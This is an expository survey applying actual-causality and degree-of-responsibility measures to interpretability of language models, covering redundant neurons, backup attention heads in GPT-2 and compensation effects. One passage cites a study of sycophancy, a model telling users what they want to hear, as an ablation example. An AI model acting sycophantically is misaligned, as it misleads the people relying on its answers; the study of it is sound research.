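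Engineers use the same idea to find faults. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) considers systems that give a wrong output. A diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would make that output consistent with the system's design. Bertossi shows that a cause and a minimal contingency set together form a minimal diagnosis. In his example, an AND gate outputs 0 into an OR gate whose other input is 1, yet the OR gate outputs 0. A fault in the OR gate explains this by itself, so the OR gate has responsibility 1 and the AND gate has 0. Bertossi's result relies on every superset of a diagnosis also being a diagnosis, which matches the third condition above.

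### Components that oppose the answer

The third condition fails when some components make the answer less likely, because removing one of them can restore an answer that was lost when another component was removed. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference, B adds 1 and N subtracts 2, and the model answers "Rome" if the total is above 0.

| Heads removed | Logit difference | "Rome" wins? |
|---|---|---|
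| None | 2 | Yes |
| A | −1 | No |
| B | 1 | Yes |
| A and N | 1 | Yes |
| A, B and N | 0 | No (tie) |

Removing A alone changes the answer, so {A} is a minimal flipping set and {A, B, N} is not. B belongs to no minimal flipping set, so the rule gives it responsibility 0. But once A and N are off, "Rome" leads by 1 and the lead depends entirely on B. Chockler and Halpern built their measure on the original Halpern–Pearl definition, under which B is therefore a cause with responsibility 1/3.

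The later definitions agree with the rule here. The updated definition excludes this contingency because removing A, which is one part of it, destroys the answer while B is still on. The modified definition excludes it because A and N were both active in the actual run. The later definitions always agree with the rule if no component affects another. In that case, the updated AC2(b) requires that no part of the contingency be a flipping set, which makes the contingency and the candidate together a minimal flipping set. Using the rule in a network with opposing heads is in effect using one of the later definitions.

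Opposing heads also make some searches unreliable. A researcher who removes a large group first, and examines its members only if the answer changes, might start with A and N. The answer would not change, and the researcher would rule out A, the most important head in the network.

### Primary heads and their backups

Preemption violates the first two conditions because a backup is inactive in the intact run and becomes active when the primary head is removed. Chockler and Halpern illustrate preemption with Suzy and Billy's rock-throwing. In the simple model, which has no variables for hitting, Suzy's throw becomes critical if Billy doesn't throw. That is one change, so her responsibility is 1/2, and so is Billy's.

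In the finer model, the contingency can keep Billy's rock from hitting, as it actually did, so the bottle stays whole if Suzy doesn't throw. Suzy's responsibility is 1 because nothing else has to change from its actual value, while Billy's is 0. Chockler and Halpern point out that this contingency may be unreasonable, since Billy throws accurately and still misses. If the modeller disallows it, Suzy's throw is critical only when Billy doesn't throw, and her responsibility returns to 1/2.

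The same calculation works for the earlier network with a primary head P, a backup B and the backup's early stage R. P's responsibility depends on which of these variables are in the model and on whether the researcher may freeze B at 0 after removing P:

| Variables in the model | Freezing B allowed | Freezing B not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| P and R (the effect of B is built into the output) | Not applicable: 1/2 | Not applicable: 1/2 |
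| P, R and B | 1 | 1/2 |
| P and B | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows match Suzy's three values. The last row is 0 because the model leaves out R. Without R, the answer is lost only when P and B are both off, and if the researcher rules that out, no contingency remains. So a ban on freezing makes sense only if the model includes something earlier in the backup path that the researcher can switch off.

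The flipping-set rule instead assigns 1/2 to each head, because {P, B} is a minimal flipping set. If freezing is allowed, Chockler and Halpern's definition assigns 1 to P and 0 to B. The flipping-set rule overcounts because B is already silent in the actual run, so "removing" it changes nothing.

### Counting joint causes

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition needs a different formula for degree of responsibility. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) notes that Chockler and Halpern's original formula assumes every cause is a single event. If two heads are each enough to produce the answer, only the pair is a cause under the modified definition, so the original formula, taken literally, would give each head a responsibility of 0.

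Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use a version of degree of responsibility that handles joint causes. They study a group of agents that act in sequence with only partial information. For each cause that includes at least one of an agent's actions, m is the number of that agent's actions in the cause, and k is the number of variables in the cause plus the number in its contingency. The agent's responsibility is the largest value of m/k over all such causes.

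For a single component, m is 1, so its responsibility is 1/(size of the cause + size of the contingency). If two heads are each enough to produce the behavior, they form a cause of size 2 with an empty contingency, so each has responsibility 1/2. If n equal heads are active and t are needed, every cause contains n − t + 1 heads, so the formula for equal heads still holds. Strobel and colleagues' algorithm provides both sizes because it returns every minimal cause with a smallest contingency, but only for input features.

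The two formulas give different results for preemption. Triantafyllou and colleagues' k includes variables that the contingency merely holds at their actual values, while Chockler and Halpern's k leaves them out. P is a cause by itself, but the contingency has to hold B at its actual value, so P's responsibility is 1/(1+1) = 1/2 with the first k and 1 with the second. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) also counts the whole contingency, taking k to be the size of the smallest W, and so do Chockler and colleagues in their simplified definition for two-valued variables. Anyone who reports a responsibility for a head with a backup should therefore say which count they used.

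Triantafyllou and colleagues think that counting frozen variables can assign an agent too little responsibility. In their example, an assassin can poison a victim's water at either of two moments, and will do so at the second only if the water is still clean. He poisons it at the first, and the victim dies. His responsibility is 1/2, because the contingency has to include blocking his second attempt. It would have been 1 if he had planned only one attempt. They propose measures that don't count an agent's own actions in the contingency, which restores his responsibility to 1.

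This matters for a network if the researcher wants to credit a whole layer. Suppose P and B are neurons in successive stages of one block, and the block produces the answer through P but would otherwise have produced it through B. The block is then in the same position as the assassin. Removing the block destroys the answer, so a responsibility of 1 seems right for the block even if 1/2 is right for P.

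### From one prompt to many

A degree of responsibility, like an actual cause, is specific to one prompt. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame covers several contexts at once. It is the expected responsibility of an action, given what the agent believed before acting. The agent considers various situations possible, each consisting of a causal model M and a context u, and assigns each a probability. Blame is the weighted sum

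Σ Pr(M, u) × (responsibility of X = x for φ in that situation, once X has been set to x).

In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But if each rifle is equally likely to have the live bullets, each marksman has blame 1/10.

Before throwing, Suzy thinks four situations are equally likely: the bottle is already broken, Billy's rock will hit at the same moment as hers, hers will hit first, or Billy won't throw. Her responsibility in these situations is 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her blame, which is the average, is 5/8. Disallowing the contingency in which Billy's accurate throw misses lowers her responsibility in the third situation to 1/2 and her blame to 1/2.

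A natural way to adapt this to a network component is to compute the component's responsibility on each prompt and take the average. Halpern allows the probabilities in the definition of blame to come from statistics as well as personal belief, so using the frequencies of prompts instead of beliefs is a small change. The average still differs from blame in three ways.

First, blame covers uncertainty about how the world works, such as a doctor's ignorance of a drug's side effects, whereas a trained network's weights are fixed and known. Second, blame sets X to the same value x in every situation, because it evaluates one action. An average over prompts normally leaves each head at its own activation on each prompt, and forcing a normally inactive head on would measure something else. Third, the outcome usually changes from prompt to prompt, for instance from "the model answers Rome" to "the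 model answers Paris".

The researcher also has to decide whether to include wrong answers when averaging responsibility. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 prompts right, and a head has responsibility 1/2 for each right answer. The head's average responsibility is 0.5 over the correct prompts but 0.4 over all 100, because nothing can cause a correct answer that didn't occur, so the head's responsibility is 0 on the other 20.

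Averaging responsibility over many prompts can show that a component contributes even if it makes no difference on one of them. Halpern observes that a polluting company can have some blame even when it isn't a cause of the fish dying in the actual case, because the other company might have dumped less. In a network, suppose the answer needs a logit difference of at least 4, and head B always adds 3. Head A adds 5 on 80 prompts and only 2 on the other 20. B makes no difference on the 80 prompts and is critical on the 20, so its average responsibility under the modified definition is 0.2. A is critical on all 100, so its average is 1.

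Averaging a head's degree of responsibility across prompts can hide the difference between redundancy and specialisation. The average is 1/2 for a head that always shares its function with one equally capable head, and also for a head that performs its function alone on half the prompts and is inactive on the rest. Only the spread of values distinguishes these cases, since the first head has responsibility 1/2 on every prompt, while the second has 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the others.

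Researchers can make the same mistake by defining the outcome over a whole dataset. Suppose head A alone produces the right answer on 50 prompts and head B alone does so on the other 50, so neither head is redundant on any prompt. If the outcome is "the model gets at least 40 of the 100 prompts right", removing either head leaves 50 right answers and removing both leaves none. Each head then has responsibility 1/2 for this outcome, as two redundant heads would, so a group ablation scored by overall accuracy can't establish redundancy by itself.

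### Low responsibility as fault tolerance

Chockler and Halpern also treat responsibility as a measure of fault tolerance. They apply it to model checking, in which software proves that a system meets a specification. Suppose the specification requires that some condition eventually hold. If the condition holds in only one of the states the system passes through, that state has responsibility 1. If it holds in three, each has responsibility 1/3, and the system still meets the specification if the condition fails in any two of them.

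Chockler and colleagues apply degree of responsibility to system design. A component with responsibility 1 is a single point of failure, and a designer who wants every component "backed up at least twice" can require that none have a responsibility above 1/3. A very low responsibility, such as 1/100, may mean that the system has more redundancy than it needs, or that the specification leaves out something the designer wanted, such as a requirement that the condition hold more than once.

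The rule applies directly to a network that meets the three conditions. The smallest flipping set is always minimal, so if it has m members, each of them has responsibility 1/m, and no component has more. So if the highest responsibility in the network is 1/m, removing any m − 1 components leaves the answer unchanged. The responsibility of a single component doesn't show how many removals are safe. In the four-head circuit above, D has responsibility 1/3, but removing just A and B changes the answer. Pruning many components with low responsibility together can also be unsafe, since a hundred heads with responsibility 1/100 each may be the only ones that produce the answer.

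Preemption causes a problem for this interpretation. If the researcher may freeze the backup, B, without counting that as a change, P has responsibility 1, which should make it a single point of failure. But removing P does not change the answer, because B takes over. The high value reasonably describes what produced the answer on this run, but it is misleading about what would happen if P failed.

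For questions about robustness, it is better to count only removals and let everything else respond normally. Chockler and colleagues do this for logic circuits, where only the inputs can change and the gates always recompute. They note that responsibility then depends only on the function the circuit computes, not its internal structure. Any circuit that computes A1 OR A2 gives each input a responsibility of 1/2 when both are on, including the three designs that the modified definition treats differently.

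### Totals and the number of contingencies

Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. The total is 6 for the six winning voters in a 6–5 election, 11/6 for the 11 voters in an 11–0 election, and 1 for two heads that are each sufficient alone. For n equal heads of which t are needed, it is n/(n − t + 1). Under the three conditions, the total is at least 1 if any component is a cause, because the m members of the smallest flipping set have 1/m each. Halpern warns that responsibility doesn't behave like a probability. It also isn't a share of a fixed amount of credit. If Suzy and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle together and one rock is enough to break it, each has responsibility 1/2, which might be read as a reason for each to pay $50. If it takes both rocks, each has responsibility 1, and we can't read off from those values how to divide the $100.

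The measure also doesn't depend on how many contingencies make a component critical, since only the smallest one counts. Suppose the answer occurs if head H is on, or if nine other heads, S1 to S9, are all on. Destroying the answer requires removing H and at least one S head, so the minimal flipping sets are the nine pairs of H and one S head. All ten heads therefore have responsibility 1/2, even though H is in all nine pairs and each S head is in only one. Triantafyllou and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because the number of causes an agent takes part in is evidence of its power over the outcome. People seem to take such differences into account. Halpern cites experiments in which judgements of responsibility roughly followed the number of changes needed, and later ones in which people also considered how many ways there were to make an event critical.

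Components that can take intermediate values make the problem worse. Halpern imagines two voters who control blocks of 8 and 3 votes and both support the winner. If each must cast the whole block for one candidate, the first has responsibility 1 and the second has 0. If blocks can be split, the first voter could divide hers 4–4, which would make the second critical, so his responsibility rises to 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if he had one vote and she had a thousand. Similarly, if heads can be scaled down to any level, a very weak head can have responsibility 1/2 for an answer that a strong head produced.

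Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the variables, so that a component's responsibility is its own weight divided by the combined weight of the component and its lightest contingency. If a porch carries loads of 900 and 100 pounds, and either alone would break it, their responsibilities are 0.9 and 0.1. But if the porch can hold 999 pounds, both loads are needed to break it, so the contingency is empty and each load has responsibility 1 regardless of its weight.

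Halpern's other suggestion is to count the proportion of possible changes that make a component critical. The voter with 3 votes would then have responsibility 3/8, because three of the eight ways to change the larger block make him critical. Halpern says he hasn't explored the consequences. One difficulty appears in the ten-head network, where all 511 ways to change the S heads make H critical. H would therefore have responsibility 1, even though removing it doesn't change the answer, and each S head would have 1/511. The Shapley value, which averages a component's contribution over every order of adding the components, is a more established way to account for all the contingencies.

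## Evidence that neurons in language models are jointly redundant

The calculations so far concern invented networks. In 2024, the evidence that components of real language models are jointly redundant was incomplete. Mueller warned that ablating one component at a time systematically misses redundant causes. He expected such causes to be common, because researchers can prune a network or train a smaller copy of it with little loss of performance. But he acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The best-documented examples of redundancy, such as GPT-2's backup heads, were cases of preemption.

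His reason for doubt was that joint effects in networks are often additive, and ablating one component at a time can detect additive contributions. Overdetermination is harder to detect when the response levels off. In Mueller's example, either of two neurons can raise the activation of a later neuron B to roughly the level that produces a behaviour, and activating both raises it only slightly more. The choice of prompts can also make two neurons look interchangeable. A neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms may appear to have nearly the same effect on a neuron that predicts country names, until the researcher tries more varied prompts.

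Mueller argues that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If they do, single ablation would hide particular kinds of feature rather than a random few, which matters even to researchers willing to miss some components to keep the search manageable. He also considers the objection that overdetermination concerns events that either happen or don't, while effects in a network come in degrees. Removing one neuron can still show little effect if the rest of its group drives a later neuron to much the same value. Researchers also usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds some cutoff, which turns graded effects into yes-or-no verdicts.

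### Why additive effects can look redundant

In a hypothetical network, two heads each add 4 to the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris", and nothing else favours either word. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "Rome" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the logit difference. The table shows our own calculations, including the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another (0 means no change).

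| Measure | Both heads on | One removed | Both removed | Joint effect minus the two single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of "Rome" | 0.9997 | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| KL divergence from the intact prediction | 0 | 0.016 | 0.690 | 0.66 |

Each of the two heads adds 4 to the logit difference, and removing both lowers it by exactly 8. However, removing either head lowers the probability by less than 0.02, while removing both lowers it by almost 0.5, which is close to what two fully redundant heads would produce. This happens because the model is still almost certain when the logit difference falls from 8 to 4.

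The last column is the interaction between the heads. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define it for activation patching as the joint effect minus the separate effects. Larger groups have one such term for every subset of two or more components. The term is 0 if the rest of the network, including the final measure, only adds the contributions. The paper, which Mueller co-wrote, says that overdetermination and preemption "seem likely to be frequent". It bases this on how common redundancy is in neural networks, not on a new demonstration of overdetermination.

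An interaction measured in logits is better evidence of redundancy than one measured in probabilities, because the conversion to probabilities can't have produced it. For instance, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that in GPT-2's indirect-object task, removing both the heads that supply the name and their backups lowers the correct name's margin by 1.30, while the effects of the single removals add up to 0.67.

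Some papers use "redundant" for the opposite result. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) and *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) apply it to components whose joint removal does *less* damage than the sum of the single removals. This happens when one component depends on another. If head B only passes on what head A writes, removing either one destroys the answer, and removing both does no further harm. Each head is then a but-for cause of the answer. When two heads are each sufficient for the answer, removing both does more damage than the sum of the single removals.

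*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* reports "redundancy" in a medical model, where removing heads and neurons together did about 24% less damage than expected. This does not show overdetermination, which would make the joint damage larger than expected. *Gotta Catch them all* studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In two of the modes of sycophancy it examined, removing ten heads together did 1.27 to 1.48 times the summed damage of removing each one alone. The paper counts this as synergy, but overdetermination would also produce such an excess. This is weak evidence of overdetermination because the paper measured KL divergence, which can produce the same excess when the heads are purely additive.

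### How to find groups of neurons without choosing a task

The most detailed evidence comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, for communities, meaning groups of MLP neurons that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions. The search has four steps:

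1. On each of about ten million prompts, score every neuron at the final position and keep the top five in each layer. The score is |h × ∂log p/∂h|, where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's preferred next token. It estimates how much log p would change if h fell to zero.
2. Count how often each pair of neurons makes the list on the same prompt. Link the pairs that do so far more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
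3. Use a community-detection algorithm to divide this graph into tightly linked groups, and keep those with at most 128 neurons. Set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which make the list on more than a fifth of all prompts.
4. Test the groups by zero ablation on another ten million prompts.

Although a gradient is a local measure, step 1 can detect redundant neurons that single ablation overlooks if their contributions are additive. When the model is nearly certain, the gradient of log p shrinks by about the same factor for every neuron that adds to the winning margin, so their ranking stays about the same. But if two neurons act as inputs to an OR gate whose output is completely flat while both are on, both have a gradient of zero. The search is therefore probably better at finding additive groups than strict OR gates.

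Three ablation tests then apply to a group and a chosen set of its layers. The necessity test requires that removing the group's neurons raise KL from the intact prediction to at least 0.7. The sufficiency test requires that removing every other MLP neuron in those layers, except the always-on ones, leave KL at 0.2 or less. The third test removes both the group and those other neurons, leaving only the always-on neurons, and again requires a KL of at least 0.7. Without it, any group would pass the sufficiency test in layers that contribute nothing to the prediction.

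Thousands of communities passed the tests on some prompts. Together they accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the test prompts, compared with about 3% for groups with shuffled members. However, the tests treat each community as a unit, so they don't show how much each member contributes.

### Six neurons that follow "an"

One community makes the model continue "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. It has six neurons, one in each of six layers:

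- L2:5664
- L5:3846
- L8:13390
- L12:14182
- L13:3604
- L14:11888

The first number in each label is the neuron's layer, which alone identifies the neuron from here on. In one of Shilov and colleagues' examples, the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", but removing the six neurons changes it to "crucial".

On 8,000 prompts that end in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median KL of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, gave 0.053. Removing all the neurons except the four always-on ones did less damage (3.15) than removing the six alone. A likely explanation is that some other neurons in these layers make the wrong words more likely, and that the six normally outweigh them.

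Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the community had passed the tests. They removed all the other MLP neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones, then ran the model with each of the 64 possible subsets of the community's six neurons. With all six present, the average KL was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, so testing them only one at a time would have shown almost no effect. Removing L14 and L5 together raised it to 0.65, and removing L12 as well raised it to 2.20. With all six removed, it was 4.56.

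The neurons differ in strength. L14 alone lowers KL from 4.56 to 0.68, and L14 with L5 lowers it to 0.07, about as low as the full community does. But L14 is not essential, since L5 and L12 together lower KL to about 0.2. The paper calls this pattern "redundant voting", in which members contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

### Responsibilities from the published figures

Shilov and colleagues don't calculate degrees of responsibility, so we calculated the values here from their figures. We treat each of the six neurons as either on or removed, let everything downstream respond normally, and count the prediction as lost if average KL reaches a given threshold. The flipping-set rule then gives each neuron's responsibility.

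The paper takes 0.65 and 2.20 from a plot that shows the most damaging subset for each number of removals, so no pair does more damage than L14 and L5, and no three do more than L14, L5 and L12.

| Average KL at which the prediction counts as lost | Flipping set | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | L14 and L5 | 1/2 each; at most 1/2 for the other four |
| 0.7 | L14, L5 and L12 | 1/3 each; at most 1/3 for the other three |
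| 3 | Four or more neurons | At most 1/4 for any neuron |

At 0.5, removing the pair is enough to lose the prediction, but at 0.7 it is not quite enough and a third removal is needed.

The 0.7 threshold matches the paper's own necessity test, but nothing about the network makes it a better choice than 0.5. L14's responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/3 only because we require a slightly larger change in the prediction. L14 and L5 also have equal responsibility at both thresholds, although L14 is the stronger neuron on its own. A single responsibility value is of little use here without its threshold, and values across a range of thresholds are more informative.

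Other communities are much less redundant. One group of seven neurons copies names from earlier in the prompt, such as "Delta" after a mention of the file "Delta.exe". Removing just one of them, L23:6134, raised average KL from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron has responsibility 1 at any threshold up to 7.37, including the first two. So neurons that regularly work together may be redundant, or one of them may be indispensable.

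The responsibilities of 1/2 and 1/3 describe a reduced network, because the other 86,006 neurons in the six layers were already off. Those neurons were active in the model's ordinary run, so strictly speaking their removal is part of the contingency. For the intact model, the necessity test gives only a lower bound. On any prompt where removing all six neurons loses the prediction, the six contain a minimal flipping set, so at least one of them has a responsibility of 1/6 or more.

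The other limit is that the figures are averages over 100 prompts, while responsibility concerns one prompt at a time. An average of 0.65 could mean a KL of 0.65 on every prompt, or a KL of 5 on 13 prompts and 0 on the other 87. In the second case, removing L14 and L5 would change the model's prediction on only 13 prompts.

The averages still allow a conclusion about individual prompts. KL can't be negative, so if it averages 0.07 over 100 prompts, it can reach 0.7 on at most ten of them. The six single removals can therefore reach 0.7 on at most 60 prompts in total. On each of the remaining 40 or more, no single removal loses the prediction, but removing all six does, because Shilov and colleagues chose prompts that had passed the tests. The true number of such prompts is probably much higher, since nearly all of the 0.07 was present before any of the six was removed.

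### Overdetermination or addition?

With a threshold of 0.7, L14 alone is enough to preserve the average prediction, and so are L5 and L12 together without L14. Since these two sets don't overlap, the prediction's survival is overdetermined in the reduced network. Mueller could not find a case of this kind in 2024. But he contrasted such cases with additive contributions, which KL can fail to reveal.

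To see whether addition could explain the results, we assume that the six neurons add to the margin m between words that begin with a vowel and all other words. Without them, m is −4.5. L14 adds 4.7, L5 adds 4.2, L12 adds 2.2 and the other three together add 2.5. If the intact model is almost certain of a vowel, KL is roughly ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) plus the 0.06 that remains when all six neurons are on. We chose these numbers to fit the published ones.

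| Neurons kept | Published average KL | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All but L14 and L5 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| All but L14, L5 and L12 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| L14 and L5 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| L5 and L12 | About 0.2 | 0.20 |
| L14 only | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| None | 4.56 | 4.57 |

A model with six adjustable numbers should fit eight results fairly well, so this fit shows only that the published KL values don't rule out additive neurons. However, Shilov and colleagues found that L5 with L12 preserves the prediction at least as well as L14 with L12. The additive model predicts a worse result for L5 with L12 (0.20) than for L14 with L12 (0.15), because it treats L5 as the weaker neuron. Either L14 and L5 are nearly equal in strength, or the neurons interact non-additively.

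Measuring the margin after each single removal would help show how the neurons' contributions combine. If they are additive, removing L14 should lower the margin by several points even though the prediction hardly changes. If L14 and the others feed something like an OR gate, the margin should barely move. Recording the other neurons' activations would also help, because the six lie in successive layers and a later one might become more active when an earlier one is missing. Part of the apparent overdetermination would then be preemption.

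We think the six neurons overdetermine the prediction, probably largely because their contributions add up, like the votes in an 11–0 election. If so, each neuron would be easy to find with a measure that doesn't level off.

### Features and tasks that no single component controls

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) reports the measurement that is missing for the "an" neurons, but for heads in a vision-language model. The researchers showed models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. In one model, Qwen-VL 7B, they found 21 heads that favour the remembered colour over the visible one. They then tested removal on 212 images for which the model had correctly answered from memory. Removing all 21 heads together changed the answer on 145 of these images (68.4%). On 85.5% of those 145, removing each head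 on its own never changed the answer.

That makes 124 images on which every head has a responsibility of at most 1/2 for the answer. Because Lietzow and colleagues counted changed answers image by image, this result doesn't depend on averages as the neuron figures do. They also measured logits, and found that removing a single head did lower the remembered colour's margin, by between 0.2 and 1.7. So the heads jointly overdetermine which colour wins, while each contributes separately to the size of the lead. This is diffuse addition, which a test that counts only changed answers would miss. The effect was more concentrated in another model, PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

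Removing a single unit can also have a small effect because a feature is spread over many units. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* found that removing one unit hardly mattered, then removed a whole direction from a layer's output. A direction is a fixed pattern across the output vector, and many units can contribute to it. Removing the direction that separates function words from content words did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. The model clearly uses this feature, even though removing a single unit has little effect.

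The paper's group ablation is weaker evidence of redundancy than it first appears. Removing the specially designed units from every layer at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from removing them one layer at a time add up to about 3.5. But removing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary units raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the joint damage was not specific to the special units. To demonstrate overdetermination, the experiment would have to keep only a few of the units that carry a feature and show that the feature still works. Without that test, the evidence favours a feature spread over many units, each carrying a small share.

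Averages can also make specialised components look redundant. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied features in GPT-2 that each respond to a particular name in the indirect-object task. Removing one of them lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when its own name was the answer and had almost no effect otherwise. Removing the top ten together lowered the average over all prompts only from 3.71 to 3.32, and removing 15 gave 3.33. The paper infers that the network has redundant pathways. But if the ten names were the answer on 58% of the prompts, a loss of 0.67 on each of those would account for the whole fall of 0.39. The large remaining difference shows that most of the information about the name travels by other routes, but not that any of those routes would be sufficient alone.

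*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examined a model that tends to rely on names as a shortcut, and swapped the names to measure how often it still did so. Removing any one head changed this rate by at most 8.8 percentage points. Removing all the heads in the most influential layer lowered it from 66.9% to 54.7%. No single layer reproduced the effect of blocking a window of four layers. The paper says the model reads the name "redundantly", but adds that each layer carries part of it, which describes additive contributions. Some heads also reduce the model's reliance on the name, so the effects of removing a large group of heads can partly cancel out.

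In other studies, a small effect from removing components is even weaker evidence of redundancy. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, ranked the heads and MLP layers of a version of Llama-3.1-8B by how well each one's direct contribution predicted the right answer. When the task was to choose the correct definition of a medical term, removing the top 20 components reduced accuracy from 76.1% to chance (20%). When the task was to decide whether a term was jargon, accuracy fell only slightly, whether they removed top-ranked or random components. Keng and Sun conclude that the second task relies on many components together. This may be true, but the intact model scored only 58.8% on that task, and guessing would score 50%, so removing even an essential component could not have lowered accuracy much.

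Comparing targeted removals with random ones can show that a ranking has picked the wrong components. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied a model trained on gene activity in single cells rather than on language. Removing up to 50 heads that seemed to encode gene regulation didn't significantly reduce performance, which the paper attributes to distributed redundancy. But removing just 20 random heads caused a significant, though small, drop. If the network were redundant throughout, removing the random heads should have done no more harm. It seems more likely that the ranking selected heads that matter little for this task.

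Choosing components by their individual effects creates the opposite problem, because it tends to miss components that matter only in combination. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured interactions directly by removing 184 pairs of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B. The interactions were noisy and formed no consistent pattern across 16 prompts, which supports treating the neurons' effects as roughly additive. However, the pairs came from the 20 or 30 neurons with the highest individual importance, so neurons that matter only in combination had little chance of being tested.

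## Backup attention heads that take over when others are removed

Researchers have studied takeover by backup components most closely in the smallest GPT-2 model, on the indirect-object task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found the backup heads by accident while checking whether they had missed anything.

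### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Each sentence uses one name twice and another once, and the right answer is the name used once. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. It replaces one head's output with its output on a sentence about three unrelated people, but only along the route to a chosen target. The other heads stay at their normal values, so any change at the target must have come along that route. The first target was the logits, and the next targets were the heads that affected the logits. In the order in which the model computes them, the steps are:

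1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, which look for whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, send a similar signal with the help of previous-token heads.
2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pick up this signal from the second "John". They pass it on to the name-mover heads and steer them away from "John".
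3. Three name-mover heads therefore attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output, which raises its logit.

The name-movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then head, both counted from 0. On average they gave 59% of their attention to the right name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the model's internal representation of various names through each head's weights. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

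The signal in step 2 mostly carries the position of the repeated name. When the researchers reversed only this position information, the wrong name scored 0.99 higher than the right one. When they replaced only the information about which name was repeated, the right name still scored 2.45 higher.

Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them negative name-movers. The full circuit, the subset of the model's components said to carry out the task, has 26 heads in seven classes.

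### How the backups came to light

Because most classes contained several similar heads, Wang and colleagues removed all three name-movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

When the researchers repeated path patching after removing the name-mover heads, other heads were supplying the name. The negative name-movers had also weakened, and one of them, head 10.7, had begun to raise the score of the right answer. Among the heads not already assigned to another class, they chose the eight with the largest direct effects after the removal and called them backup name-movers.

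These eight heads behave in different ways. Four act much like name-movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. Wang and colleagues describe their cut-off for including a head, an effect of at least 2%, as arbitrary. This matters because later methods have been judged against the list.

The backups also exposed a weakness in the usual test of a circuit, which compares the performance of the circuit's heads alone with that of the full model. The 26-head circuit fell short of the full model by 0.46. A smaller circuit without the backups or the negative name-movers differed from it by only 0.1, so a circuit can score well on this test even when the backups are left out.

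Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. A complete circuit should still perform like the full model when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed when they removed random groups of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the most damaging groups, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was incomplete even with the backup heads.

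### The Hydra effect and later findings

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation, although it could still encourage it. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself might occasionally break components and so reward robustness.

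Their experiment tested whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. Then they replaced one layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts and measured the later layers again. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer, layer 20, contribute much more to that logit.

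When a middle layer was ablated, changes in later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the ablated layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. But nearly all the compensation there came from MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The 92% figure is therefore poor evidence that one component takes over another's job.

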